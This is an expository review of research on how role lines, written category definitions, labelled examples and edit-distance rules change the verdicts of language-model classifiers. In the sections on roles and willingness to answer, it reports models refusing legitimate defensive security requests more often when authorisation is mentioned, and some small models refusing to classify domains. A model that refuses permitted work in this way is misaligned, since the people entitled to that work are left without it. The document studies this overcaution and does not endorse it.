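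Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, used a format closer to Welch's. They put one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and its description in the system prompt, and asked for a one-word answer on whether a text was hate speech. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On about 20,600 Twitter posts, switching the type from ENFP to ESFP, which changes only one of the four traits, changed Qwen2.5 7B's verdict in 63% of cases. Switching from INTJ to ISTJ changed it in only 8%.

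Yuan and colleagues also subtracted the model's raw score for "no" from its raw score for "yes". The difference equals the log-odds of "yes" when those are the only possible answers. With the ESFP role, the difference was above zero for every post, so the classifier always answered "yes". With ENFP, the differences were spread around zero and leaned slightly towards "no".

The direction of such shifts is hard to guess. In the same paper's survey of 293 people, the personality types that labelled the most texts as hateful all had the "feeling" trait, but in the models, roles with the opposite "thinking" trait produced higher scores for "yes". A designer therefore can't assume that a cybersecurity role will make a model as suspicious as a real analyst.

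Measuring how far a role moves a model from its default requires a test without a role. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with and without roles on 1,200 statements about six minority groups. Its simple roles consisted of an identity and the job of data annotator. In this test, adding a simple role made the model less likely to flag statements as hate speech. For all six groups, it missed more hate speech with either the minority or the majority role than with no role. For statements about women, it missed 45.7% with no role, 59.8% as a woman and 68.5% as a man, while its false positive rate fell from 3.5% to 1.8% with both roles. These figures differ from the paper's own summary, which describes results without a role as typically falling between those of the minority and majority roles.

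Newer models also respond to roles. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed a flawed assistant for screening clinical trial patients, using 800 personas from four professions. For GPT, the association between profession and chosen priority, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 with personas and 0.06 without them. A role probably has more influence on a choice of priorities, which has no single right answer, than on a question of fact.

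Written rules are easier to inspect and edit than a role when adjusting how readily a classifier flags content. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that detailed rules reduced over-flagging.

### Effect on style and willingness to answer

A role can also make a model less likely to meet requirements on the form of its answer. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared real requests in which users had assigned a role with versions that left the role out. Both versions contained the same one to three checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. With the role, all eight models met the requirements less often, by 17 to 30 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 78.4% to 58.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.9% to 58.0%.

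Compliance fell most for instructions about keywords, length and fixed closing phrases, and less for those about titles and section labels. These requests put the role in the user's message and called for long answers, so the drop is probably much smaller for a one-word verdict. The most likely problem for Welch's classifier is an unrequested explanation after the True or False, which software can prevent by restricting the output to those two labels.

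Roles can also change whether a model answers. When Hu and colleagues gave a model the role of "Safety Monitor", it refused 70.9% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 53.2%. That role was about safety, and the requests were designed to trick the model into misbehaving, so we can't predict from this result how a security analyst's role would affect legitimate work.

A role line might reduce refusals on security tasks by presenting the work as defensive. This would be useful, since some small models in Welch's experiment refused to classify domains. But no one seems to have directly tested whether a security classifier refuses less often with a role line than without one.

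The closest evidence, however, suggests that mentioning authorisation can make models refuse more often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students had made to language models while defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. The requests that mentioned authorisation may have been more sensitive to begin with, but removing those statements from the same requests lowered refusals from 21.8% to 13.7%. Models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make false ones.

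Campbell and colleagues suspect that a system prompt describing an authorised security agent could have the same effect, but they didn't test one. They tested models from 2024 using claims made by users, and models may give less weight to users than to a system prompt. The models refused none of the requests about log analysis, which uses few words associated with attacks. They may be similarly unlikely to refuse to classify a domain name.

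A better argument for a role line is that it gives context in few words. Welch's names the field and the type of attack in eleven words, which could help a model interpret a bare domain name if the prompt contained little else. But the next sentence of Welch's prompt already describes the task.

### How to test a role line

A designer can settle the question for a particular classifier by running the same rules on the same labelled domains, with and without the role line. Suppose the test contains 200 typosquats and 800 genuine domains, and gives these invented results:

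| | Without role line | With role line |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquats caught | 160 | 170 |
| Genuine domains wrongly flagged | 40 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 2.49 | 2.57 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The role line left accuracy unchanged but lowered the model's threshold for flagging a domain. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed detection. In live traffic, where genuine domains are far more common, the same change would add many more false alarms than correct detections.

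The totals also don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction. The ten extra catches might consist of 14 typosquats newly caught and 4 newly missed. McNemar's test uses only these changed verdicts. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 3%. The designer should run the same test on the genuine domains, and should run each version at least twice, since Chiba and colleagues found that even identical requests sometimes produce different verdicts. The designer should also count refusals and invalid answers separately, because software that treats them as False would make them look like missed typosquats.

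A third version with an unrelated role, such as marine biologist, helps identify the cause. Hu and colleagues found that models trained on another model's reasoning improved on some tasks with almost any role, so a gain from the cybersecurity role may have nothing to do with cybersecurity. If the marine biologist role works equally well, the designer has no reason to credit the named expertise. If the cybersecurity role only changes the threshold, the designer can replace it with a rule for doubtful cases.

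## Whether models follow written category definitions

Written definitions change how a language model labels text, but the model may also rely on what a label's name usually means. In tests, small open models mostly did not follow definitions that contradicted the label names. The strongest models of 2026 almost always follow a single redefinition, but nobody seems to have published a test of them on a full codebook with swapped definitions.

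### Label names and definitions

A codebook defines a set of categories so that different people label texts in the same way. Definitions are necessary because different projects use the same category name for different things. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, but CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, does not. BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, excludes all non-violent protests.

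A language model learns a general sense of "protest" from its training text, so it can label most protests correctly without a definition. A correct label therefore doesn't show whether the model used the written definition or just the category's name. The two lead to different labels only in borderline cases, such as a rally for a politician, and these may be too rare in a test to affect the accuracy score much.

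Welch's prompt has the same problem. It counts `apple-support.com` as typosquatting, whereas DomainLynx would call it combosquatting. A model would answer True if it followed Welch's list of patterns and False if it used the narrower meaning of "typosquatting". For `gogle.com`, it would answer True either way.

### Tests that separate names from definitions

Halterman and Keith devised seven tests of whether a model uses its codebook. Four of them need no labelled texts:

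- Does the model return only labels that are in the codebook?
- Given a definition word for word, can it name the category?
- Can it label the codebook's own examples?
- Do its answers stay the same when the categories appear in a different order?

The other three tests need texts with known labels. In one, Halterman and Keith added a note to a category saying it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, it must answer correctly with both, with neither and with each one alone. The other two tests replace the label names with neutral ones, such as LABEL_1, or swap the names between definitions.

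*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) adapts three of these tests to political event coding, in which the model labels what one named party does to another. In the paper's running example, the Algerian human rights activist Salaheddine Sidhoum stages a hunger strike in prison against abuses by the security forces, and the correct label is PROTEST.

| Test | Change to the codebook | Answer that follows the definitions | What another answer suggests |
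|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | The entries appear in reverse order | PROTEST | The position of an entry affects the verdict |
| Neutral names | A placeholder replaces the name PROTEST | The placeholder | The model needs the familiar name |
| Swapped definitions | The definition of a protest now has the name MOBILIZE | MOBILIZE | If the answer is PROTEST, the model may be using the name's usual meaning |

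Halterman and Keith tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using the BFRS codebook. Reordering the categories changed some of each model's answers. They ran the tests with labelled texts on two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. Both did poorly on the elephant test and did worse with neutral or swapped category names than with the original names.

In a sample of Mistral-7B's answers, the model labelled a sentence in favour of more education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It also chose RALLY for an article that contained the word "rally" but fitted the definition of a demonstration.

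The wording and layout of a codebook still mattered. Halterman and Keith rewrote each codebook so that every category had a label, a short definition and notes on what to include and exclude. On the CCC data, this raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 from 0.51 to 0.65. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each category, giving more weight to common categories.

### Better definitions and unstable answers

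He and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,033 examples in 15 categories. They measured macro-F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores with each category weighted equally. The average score was 0.457 with only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with an enriched codebook.

The enriched codebook added examples and rules for cases that are easy to confuse. For instance, a promise of aid belongs under AGREE and a delivery of aid under AID. Peacekeepers sent to help also belong under AID, not under MOBILIZE. All four models scored highest with this version. The improvement came mainly from fine distinctions, which aren't clear from the category names. When He and colleagues scored the same answers only on whether they indicated cooperation or conflict, the average score rose only from 0.893 to 0.914.

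Reversing the order of the enriched codebook's entries, however, changed 21.2% of the predictions on a subset of 312 examples, far more than the variation of at most 6.1% that Chiba and colleagues found between identical requests. Accuracy barely moved, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. A researcher who checked only accuracy would miss the problem, even though the records for particular people and governments would differ.

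The neutral-name test was more encouraging. When He and colleagues replaced the category names with placeholders, the models still reached a weighted F1 of 0.566 with the short definitions and 0.519 with the enriched codebook, but only 0.152 with labelled examples without full definitions. So these models could get much of a category's meaning from its definition when the name carried no information.

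When the definitions were swapped, the models scored only 0.105 with the short codebook and 0.081 with the enriched one. Adding an instruction to reason step by step raised the score with the enriched codebook to 0.152, but the models still often gave the original label.

He and colleagues warn that the neutral-name and swap results do not isolate the effect of familiar names, because those tests changed only the label of each entry and left other mentions of the old names in place. In the swapped version, the definition of a protest is labeled MOBILIZE, but the opening instruction still gives PROTEST as the label for a protest that makes a demand. Some definitions also mention other categories by their old names. A model that answers PROTEST may therefore be following one part of a contradictory prompt. The reordering result doesn't have this weakness, because reordering keeps each name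 with its definition.

### How often models follow swapped definitions

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger swap test on three of the codebooks Halterman and Keith prepared: CCC, BFRS and Manifesto, which sorts sentences from party platforms by policy.

Let dⱼ be the definition that originally belongs to the name ℓⱼ. A rearrangement π moves every definition to a different name, so dⱼ now belongs to ℓ_π(j). For a text that people placed in category j, the answer ℓ_π(j) matches the supplied definition, ℓⱼ matches the original mapping, and any other answer matches neither.

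Mishra and colleagues used ten rearrangements and 1,000 documents per dataset. The table shows the average results for Mistral-7B and how often a random choice among the categories would match the definition.

| Dataset | Categories | Random choice | Follows the definition | Keeps the original mapping | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 8 | 12.5% | 10.75% | 55.80% | 33.45% |
| BFRS | 12 | 8.3% | 12.87% | 20.93% | 66.20% |
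| Manifesto | 49 | 2.0% | 3.24% | 30.25% | 66.51% |

Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions about as often as random choice would. Its weighted F1 was about 0.55 with the original BFRS codebook, and after the swap it gave the original label only 21% of the time. These are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the new definitions made the model less likely to give its usual answer without leading it to the correct new one.

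A larger model did somewhat better on two of the datasets. On 200 documents with one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B followed the definition for 24.5% of CCC texts, 24.5% of BFRS texts and none of the Manifesto texts, and kept the original mapping for 57.0%, 45.0% and 49.5% respectively. The smaller Llama-3-8B followed the definition slightly more often than the 70B model on CCC and Manifesto, so size alone doesn't make a model follow the definitions.

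### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's score on a codebook task. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on BFRS from 0.53 to 0.82 by training it on prompts that contained the codebook, a document and the correct label. They presented this training as a way to make the model follow instructions better.

Mishra and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three datasets and repeated the swap test. In all six cases, fine-tuning improved scores with the original codebook and also increased agreement with the original mapping under swapped definitions, the latter by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Adherence to the supplied definitions did not improve reliably. It fell by 3 to 4 points on CCC for both models, showed no clear change in three cases, and rose only for Llama on Manifesto,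 by 2 points.

The training method probably explains this. If every training example contains the same codebook, a model can learn to reproduce the labels without using the definitions. The fine-tuned model is then more accurate, but an operator who later edits a definition can't assume that the model's labels will change to match.

### Labelled examples can override a definition

Many classification prompts also contain labelled examples, which can change a model's answers. In early experiments, researchers reversed the labels on the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative". According to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), only large models could adopt the reversed labels. Even GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to the level of guessing but no lower when all the labels were wrong. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*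 (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions weakened their ability to adopt reversed labels, and that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it.

Mishra and colleagues used software to choose 20 labeled examples similar to the text being classified. Adding these examples to the BFRS codebook raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 from 0.548 to 0.774. A program that picked the most common label among the same examples, without a language model, achieved 93% of that gain.

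They then swapped two labels on the examples without changing the texts. In BFRS, for instance, examples of assassination now had the terrorism label, and vice versa. The table shows how many of the model's answers switched from one of the two labels to the other.

| Model | Prompt | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Swapped examples only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | Original codebook and swapped examples | 26% | 44% | 65% |
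| Llama-3.3-70B | Swapped examples only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Original codebook and swapped examples | 9% | 20% | 79% |

The codebook reduced the influence of the wrong labels, most of all for the larger model on Manifesto and CCC. On BFRS, both models mostly followed the examples even when the written definitions contradicted them.

Examples can also help a model apply a new mapping. When Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a new name but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 against the new mapping was at most 0.025. After they relabelled the examples with the new names, the score rose to between 0.485 and 0.704.

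This seems to conflict with *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which argues that small models cannot reverse the meanings of labels from examples. But when the prompt contains very similar examples, a model can often copy the label of the nearest one without learning a new meaning for each label. In either case, a developer who revises a definition should also relabel the examples in the prompt.

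### A detailed policy on real posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* provides the best evidence that detailed instructions help. It introduced ModerationBench, a benchmark of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky in four equal groups: random posts, posts Bluesky had flagged, similar posts it had not flagged, and posts by verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled every post by hand, and a third settled most of the disagreements.

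The models received Bluesky's policy at four levels of detail:

- the label names with short descriptions, 242 words in all;
- the labels and the reasons for the policy, taken from Bluesky's community guidelines;
- the labels and detailed rules on what each one covers and excludes;
- all three parts, which come to 177 rules and about 3,000 words.

Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The table gives results on the random posts. The general-purpose models had the full policy.

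| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4, with Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4, with its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

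On random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored nearly three times as high as Bluesky's deployed system, which flagged no safe posts but missed most of the unsafe ones. The researchers judged only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) unsafe, so this comparison depends on few cases. On posts that Bluesky had already flagged, the two systems scored 0.92 and 0.91.

Part of the gain from detail may come from a higher threshold for flagging, which can raise F1 by itself. Suppose a classifier catches 20 of 27 unsafe posts and wrongly flags 40 of 973 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.46. If its discriminability stays the same but its threshold rises until it wrongly flags only 20, it will catch about 17 unsafe posts and its F1 will be 0.53, a gain of 15%. The published F1 gains and flagging rates don't show how much of the improvement comes from a higher threshold.

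The detailed rules helped even though they only approximated the standard behind the labels. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took most of theirs from the documentation of Hive, a company whose software Bluesky uses to scan images. They had Claude Sonnet turn this material into policy text. The people who labelled the posts worked instead from Bluesky's label definitions and their own notes on difficult cases.

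Between 95% and 96% of a model's predictions stayed the same across the four versions, despite their different levels of detail. This is unsurprising because so many of the posts are plainly safe or unsafe, and the extra rules could affect only the few near a boundary.

The researchers also asked two models to justify their verdicts on the flagged posts with excerpts from the policy. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. The uncited rules aren't necessarily useless, since the guidelines also cover matters such as spam, copyright and ban evasion, which have little to do with these posts. A citation is also only weak evidence that a rule affected the verdict.

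#### Examples in place of rules

The best model, Gemini 3.5, did about as well with examples as with rules. Its F1 was 0.59 when it received ten typical posts for each label instead of the detailed policy. But the examples contained images, which made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and multiplied the cost of running GPT-5.6 by 32.

Performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the typical posts with the ten most similar posts for each label. Mishra and colleagues found that similar examples help most, but a difference in how the examples were distributed may explain the conflicting results. Mishra and colleagues' best method took the nearest examples regardless of label, so the mix of labels was a clue. In ModerationBench, every post came with ten close matches for every kind of violation, which could make an innocent post look suspicious. Mishra and colleagues also got worse results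 when they chose examples separately for each category.

#### A specialised model that adapts poorly

Llama Guard 4 is a version of the general model Llama 4 Scout that Meta trained to detect unsafe content according to a fixed list of categories. Supplying Bluesky's policy raised its F1 from 0.14 to 0.24 and cut the share of posts from verified organisations that it wrongly flagged from 15.3% to 4.5%, but it still performed far worse than Llama 4 Scout. This is consistent with the results of Mishra and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models also kept applying the mapping they had learned. Shieldstral, the one model in this benchmark trained instead to apply any supplied policy, also flagged far too many random posts.

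#### Gaps in the policy

Models that follow the same policy can still disagree about cases it doesn't settle. For some crude posts, Gemma 4 cited the definition of "rude" and flagged them, while Qwen 3.5 cited the exceptions and did not flag them. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and often could not agree on which model was right.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar case in political texts. Two models both had trouble distinguishing between claiming credit, sharing credit and simply describing events, but they settled the hard cases differently because the codebook gave no rule for them. Halterman and Keith argue in *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) that a more accurate model cannot remove the bias that an incomplete definition causes, so even a model that followed the definition perfectly would reproduce the gap.

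### Whether swapped definitions are a fair test

One could object that swapped definitions are so unnatural that a sensible reader would ignore them. If a codebook labels a hunger strike MOBILIZE, that is most likely a mistake, and a careful human coder would ask about it before applying it.

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave four models deliberately wrong definitions for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. For example, they defined "contradiction" to mean that the second sentence must be true if the first is. GPT-4 declined to answer because the definitions conflicted, but the three smaller models answered anyway.

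The swapped codebooks may also be unclear. Mishra and colleagues changed the label on each entry but not its text. In the version of the BFRS codebook that Halterman and Keith published, the entry for riots mentions violent political demonstrations by name. If Mishra and colleagues used the same text, some of their prompts contradicted themselves, much as He and colleagues' did.

The objection is weaker for a classifier in use. A developer who defines a category in an unusual way normally does so on purpose. If the model declines to answer, the developer learns that something is wrong, but if it applies the usual meaning instead, the output looks normal. Mistral-7B almost always applied the usual meaning or chose some other valid label. Only about 1% of its answers were invalid on CCC and BFRS, and 8.6% on Manifesto.

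The more serious limitation is that a swap differs from most real revisions. A swap tests whether a model can attach an unfamiliar name to a familiar concept, while a real revision usually keeps the name and moves the boundary, for instance by excluding rallies in support of a politician. A model could fail the swap test and still apply a modest change correctly. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't test new boundaries, and that it shows which mapping an answer matches but not why the model gave it.

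Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, used a more natural test. They took datasets of toxic comments and replaced each dataset's definition with one from another dataset. The definitions ranged from narrow ones, such as hate speech against people because of their race or religion, to broad ones, such as any disruptive behaviour in a game. Each plausibly described something a moderator might want to find.

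The nine models, which included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, adjusted to the definitions they received. By the dataset's own standard, the share of comments they flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low with narrow definitions and 9 to 13 points too high with the broadest ones. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so developers can't use it to tell whether a model has the definition they intended.

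Individual verdicts were harder to change than the overall flagging rate. Casanova and colleagues first gave the models only the name of the category, then added definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts. These additions corrected 34.8% of the errors, and 20.8% of those a model had made with more than 90% confidence. Some of the remaining errors may not be failures to follow the written definition, since human labels don't always match it.

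Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. Models tended to be more accurate when their explanations were more similar to the dataset's official definition, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. A developer can compare a model's explanation with the intended definition before labelling any data, which may help in choosing between models.

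### Results on newer models

Nearly all the models in the codebook tests were small or several years old. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) provides the closest evidence on frontier models, using 1,244 questions that state a new meaning for a word. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning in 99.8% of cases, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%. Without the new definition, both GPT models used the word's ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the definition determined their answers.

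A stated definition can have a large but incomplete effect. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), researchers told a model that one word now meant another, such as "letter" for "mouse", and gave it sentences to complete. Across 870 pairs of words, the average probability of the redefined word rose from 0% to 59%, while the ordinary word's fell from 18% to 2%.

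These tests are easier than applying a codebook because each question depends on one redefinition, while a codebook may have dozens of categories with exceptions and overlapping boundaries. Wu and Xiao saw signs of this difference in commercial contracts, where supplying the contract's own definition of a term corrected only about half of the errors.

Even the best models still need definitions in the prompt. Wu and Xiao wrote questions about an invented trading desk and restaurant group, each with its own vocabulary. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words with their usual meaning. If the prompt doesn't explain a name, a familiar word with a special meaning is therefore riskier than an unfamiliar word.

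Asking the model to write its own definition doesn't help much. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70% of these questions correctly with no definition, 71% with a definition it wrote from memory, and 97% with the real definition.

For Welch's classifier, these results suggest that a frontier model would probably apply the broad meaning of typosquatting and answer True for `apple-support.com`, because the prompt lists that pattern explicitly. A small open model is more likely to use the narrower meaning. Welch's labels, True and False, have one advantage over names such as PROTEST, because they have no fixed meaning in cybersecurity that a model could use instead of the prompt's definition. But the prompt still uses the word "typosquatting", so a model could still apply the narrower meaning of that word.

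## Rules that require calculation: the case of edit distance

Some rules in a system prompt require a calculation instead of a judgment about meaning. Welch's prompt, for example, tells the model to measure the edit distance between domains. Any two strings have one correct distance, which a short program can compute, but small and medium-sized language models often get it wrong. Even the correct distance isn't enough to separate fake domains from genuine ones.

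### How to calculate edit distance

The standard method for Levenshtein distance compares longer and longer beginnings of the two strings. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of string a and the first j characters of string b. If one beginning is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. In all other cases, D(i, j) is the smallest of three options:

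- Delete a character: D(i−1, j) + 1.
- Insert a character: D(i, j−1) + 1.
- Keep or substitute a character: D(i−1, j−1) + c.

Here c is 0 if the i-th character of a matches the j-th character of b, and 1 otherwise. Each option adds the cost of the last edit to the lowest cost of a smaller problem, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains.

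The table applies the formula to `gogle` (down the side) and `google` (across the top).

| | | g | o | o | g | l | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **g** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **o** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **g** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **l** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **e** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The cell where the second "g" of `gogle` meets the second "g" of `google` takes the smallest of three values. The cell above it gives 2 + 1 = 3, the cell to its left gives 1 + 1 = 2, and the diagonal cell gives 1 + 0 = 1 because the letters match, so the value is 1. The bottom right cell shows that the two full names are also one edit apart, because `gogle` is missing one "o".

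The simplest form of the Damerau-Levenshtein distance counts a swap of adjacent characters as one edit. It adds a fourth option, D(i−2, j−2) + 1, which applies when the last two characters of one prefix are the last two of the other in reverse order. The DomainLynx prompt gives `faecbook` as an example of a typo. Its Levenshtein distance from `facebook` is 2, because "e" and "c" each need a substitution, but its Damerau-Levenshtein distance is 1.

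### Why no threshold separates fakes from genuine names

The table shows six names and the strings they resemble. The last column gives a similarity score adjusted for length. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) defines this score as 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer string.

| Name | Compared with | Status | Distance | Similarity |
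|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gogle` | `google` | Fake | 1 | 0.83 |
| `eba` | `ebay` | Fake | 1 | 0.75 |
| `rnicrosoft` | `microsoft` | Fake | 2 | 0.80 |
| `apple-support` | `apple` | Fake | 8 | 0.38 |
| `duke-energy` | `dukeenergy` | Genuine | 1 | 0.91 |
| `nhl` | `nfl` | Genuine | 1 | 0.67 |

`gogle` and `duke-energy` have the same distance, so any rule that uses only the distance must treat them alike. A limit of 1 also misses `rnicrosoft`. Catching `apple-support` requires a limit of 8, but a filter with that limit would also treat `whatsapp` as a copy of `facebook`, because two eight-letter names can't be more than eight edits apart. Adjusting for length doesn't help, because the genuine `duke-energy` has the highest similarity in the table. The Damerau version gives the same distances for all six names.

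The filter could exempt any name that exactly matches an entry on a list of genuine domains. That would clear `nhl.com` and `duke-energy.com` if both were on the list, but not a small business whose name resembles a famous one. It would also not help catch `apple-support.com`.

Edit distance is still useful for finding simple typos. *The Landscape of Domain Name Typosquatting* (Spaulding, Upadhyaya and Mohaisen, 2016) describes a study in which about 99% of the fake sites were one character away from their targets. But that study generated its candidates by changing one to three characters, so it could not have found `apple-support.com`. DomainLynx, which also looked for added words, classed most of the names it flagged as combosquats.

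Information from outside the name, such as web traffic, can separate cases that edit distance cannot. Spaulding and colleagues also describe a study in which 90% of visits to `eba.com` led to a visit to `ebay.com`, while only 0.08% of requests for `nhl.com` led to `nfl.com`.

The kind of edit matters too. Lee and Yam (2022), in *TypoSwype*, point out that `faceb0ok` and `fapebook` are both one edit from `facebook`, but the first is a more likely typo because "0" and "o" are close together on a keyboard. They built a test from names exactly one edit away from 100 popular domains, and labelled a name a typosquat if it lacked a letter or if the new character was next to the expected one on the keyboard, and benign if the new character was far away. A distance rule flagged every name and had an average F1 of 0.313 across the two classes. An image-recognition network that compared the paths the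 names trace on a keyboard reached 0.63. The test shows how much information a count of edits discards, but the distance rule was certain to fail because every name was one edit away, and the labels come from keyboard layout, not from real attacks.

### What the instruction in Welch's prompt leaves out

A complete rule for this check would have the following form:

Answer True if 0 < min D(x, r) ≤ t, where r ranges over the reference list R.

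Here x is the domain to classify and t is the largest suspicious distance. Welch specifies neither R nor t. The prompt also allows either version of the distance and doesn't specify whether to include the domain's ending. With a limit of 1, `faecbook` is suspicious only under Damerau-Levenshtein, which counts swapping two adjacent letters as one edit. `paypal.co` is one edit from `paypal.com`, but the two names are identical without their endings.

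The missing reference list is the largest gap. A program with a list of 100,000 names would compare the input with each one. If the names had about ten letters, it would fill in roughly ten million cells, which is easy for a computer. The program can also stop a comparison once every number in a row exceeds the limit, because later edits never reduce the distance. A language model can't write out ten million cells, and if it recalls the wrong name to compare with, even a correct calculation gives a useless number.

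### Letters inside tokens

Even with the right target, the model receives the two names as tokens rather than letters. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which can reach a model as the single token 66917 or as the tokens 602, 8145 and 179086, for "un", "bel" and "ievable". These numbers don't show that both versions spell the same word, so the model has to learn each token's spelling from its training text.

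Tokens don't make the task impossible, however. Boman (2026) notes in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that a letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. A model could therefore memorise the counts for every token and add them up.

Edit distance is harder because the model has to align letters across token boundaries rather than add up the distances between tokens. Suppose a tokeniser splits `google` into "goog" and "le", and `gogle` into "go" and "gle". The first parts are two edits apart and the second parts one, for a total of three, but the whole names are only one edit apart.

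Research on models' internals suggests that hidden letters are only part of the problem. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with 2 to 9 billion parameters could count how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models had to give it as the next token. Most models did little better than guessing.

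Datta and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the correct count from a model's internal activity. In most layers, the probes recovered it more than 80% of the time, even for words the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, they were most accurate at the individual tokens and least accurate at the position where the model produces its answer. When this model answered incorrectly, its last layer raised the probability of its usual answer, "1", by about 30% on average.

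So the models contained the count but failed to use it. A probe can't prove that a model would otherwise have used the information, and the layer analysis covered only about 100 wrong answers. The models also had no chance to write out any steps.

Edit distance requires both knowledge of the letters and a procedure for working through them. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) separates these two difficulties more directly. Adding spelling information to a model's tokens made it better at counting letters and at finding the letter in a given position. It didn't help the model spell words backwards, and the model consistently spelled them forwards instead.

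### Dependent steps and one-word answers

Each inner cell of the table depends on three earlier cells. Comparing `gogle` with `google` requires 30 such cells. Even if a program calculates all the cells on a diagonal at the same time, it needs ten successive stages. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token.

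Written steps get around this limit, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on four tasks, including edit distance. When the models had to answer directly, their accuracy was mostly below 60%, but they learned to solve the tasks when the training examples included the intermediate steps. In a similar experiment on edit distance in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), accuracy rose from 69.2% to 94.8% across four chain-of-thought settings.

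Feng and colleagues also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, transformers of fixed depth and realistic size can't directly solve arithmetic expressions or systems of equations of every length. They did not prove this for edit distance, and their proofs concern what happens as inputs grow. Domain names are short, so a large model might be able to calculate the distance between two of them in a single pass.

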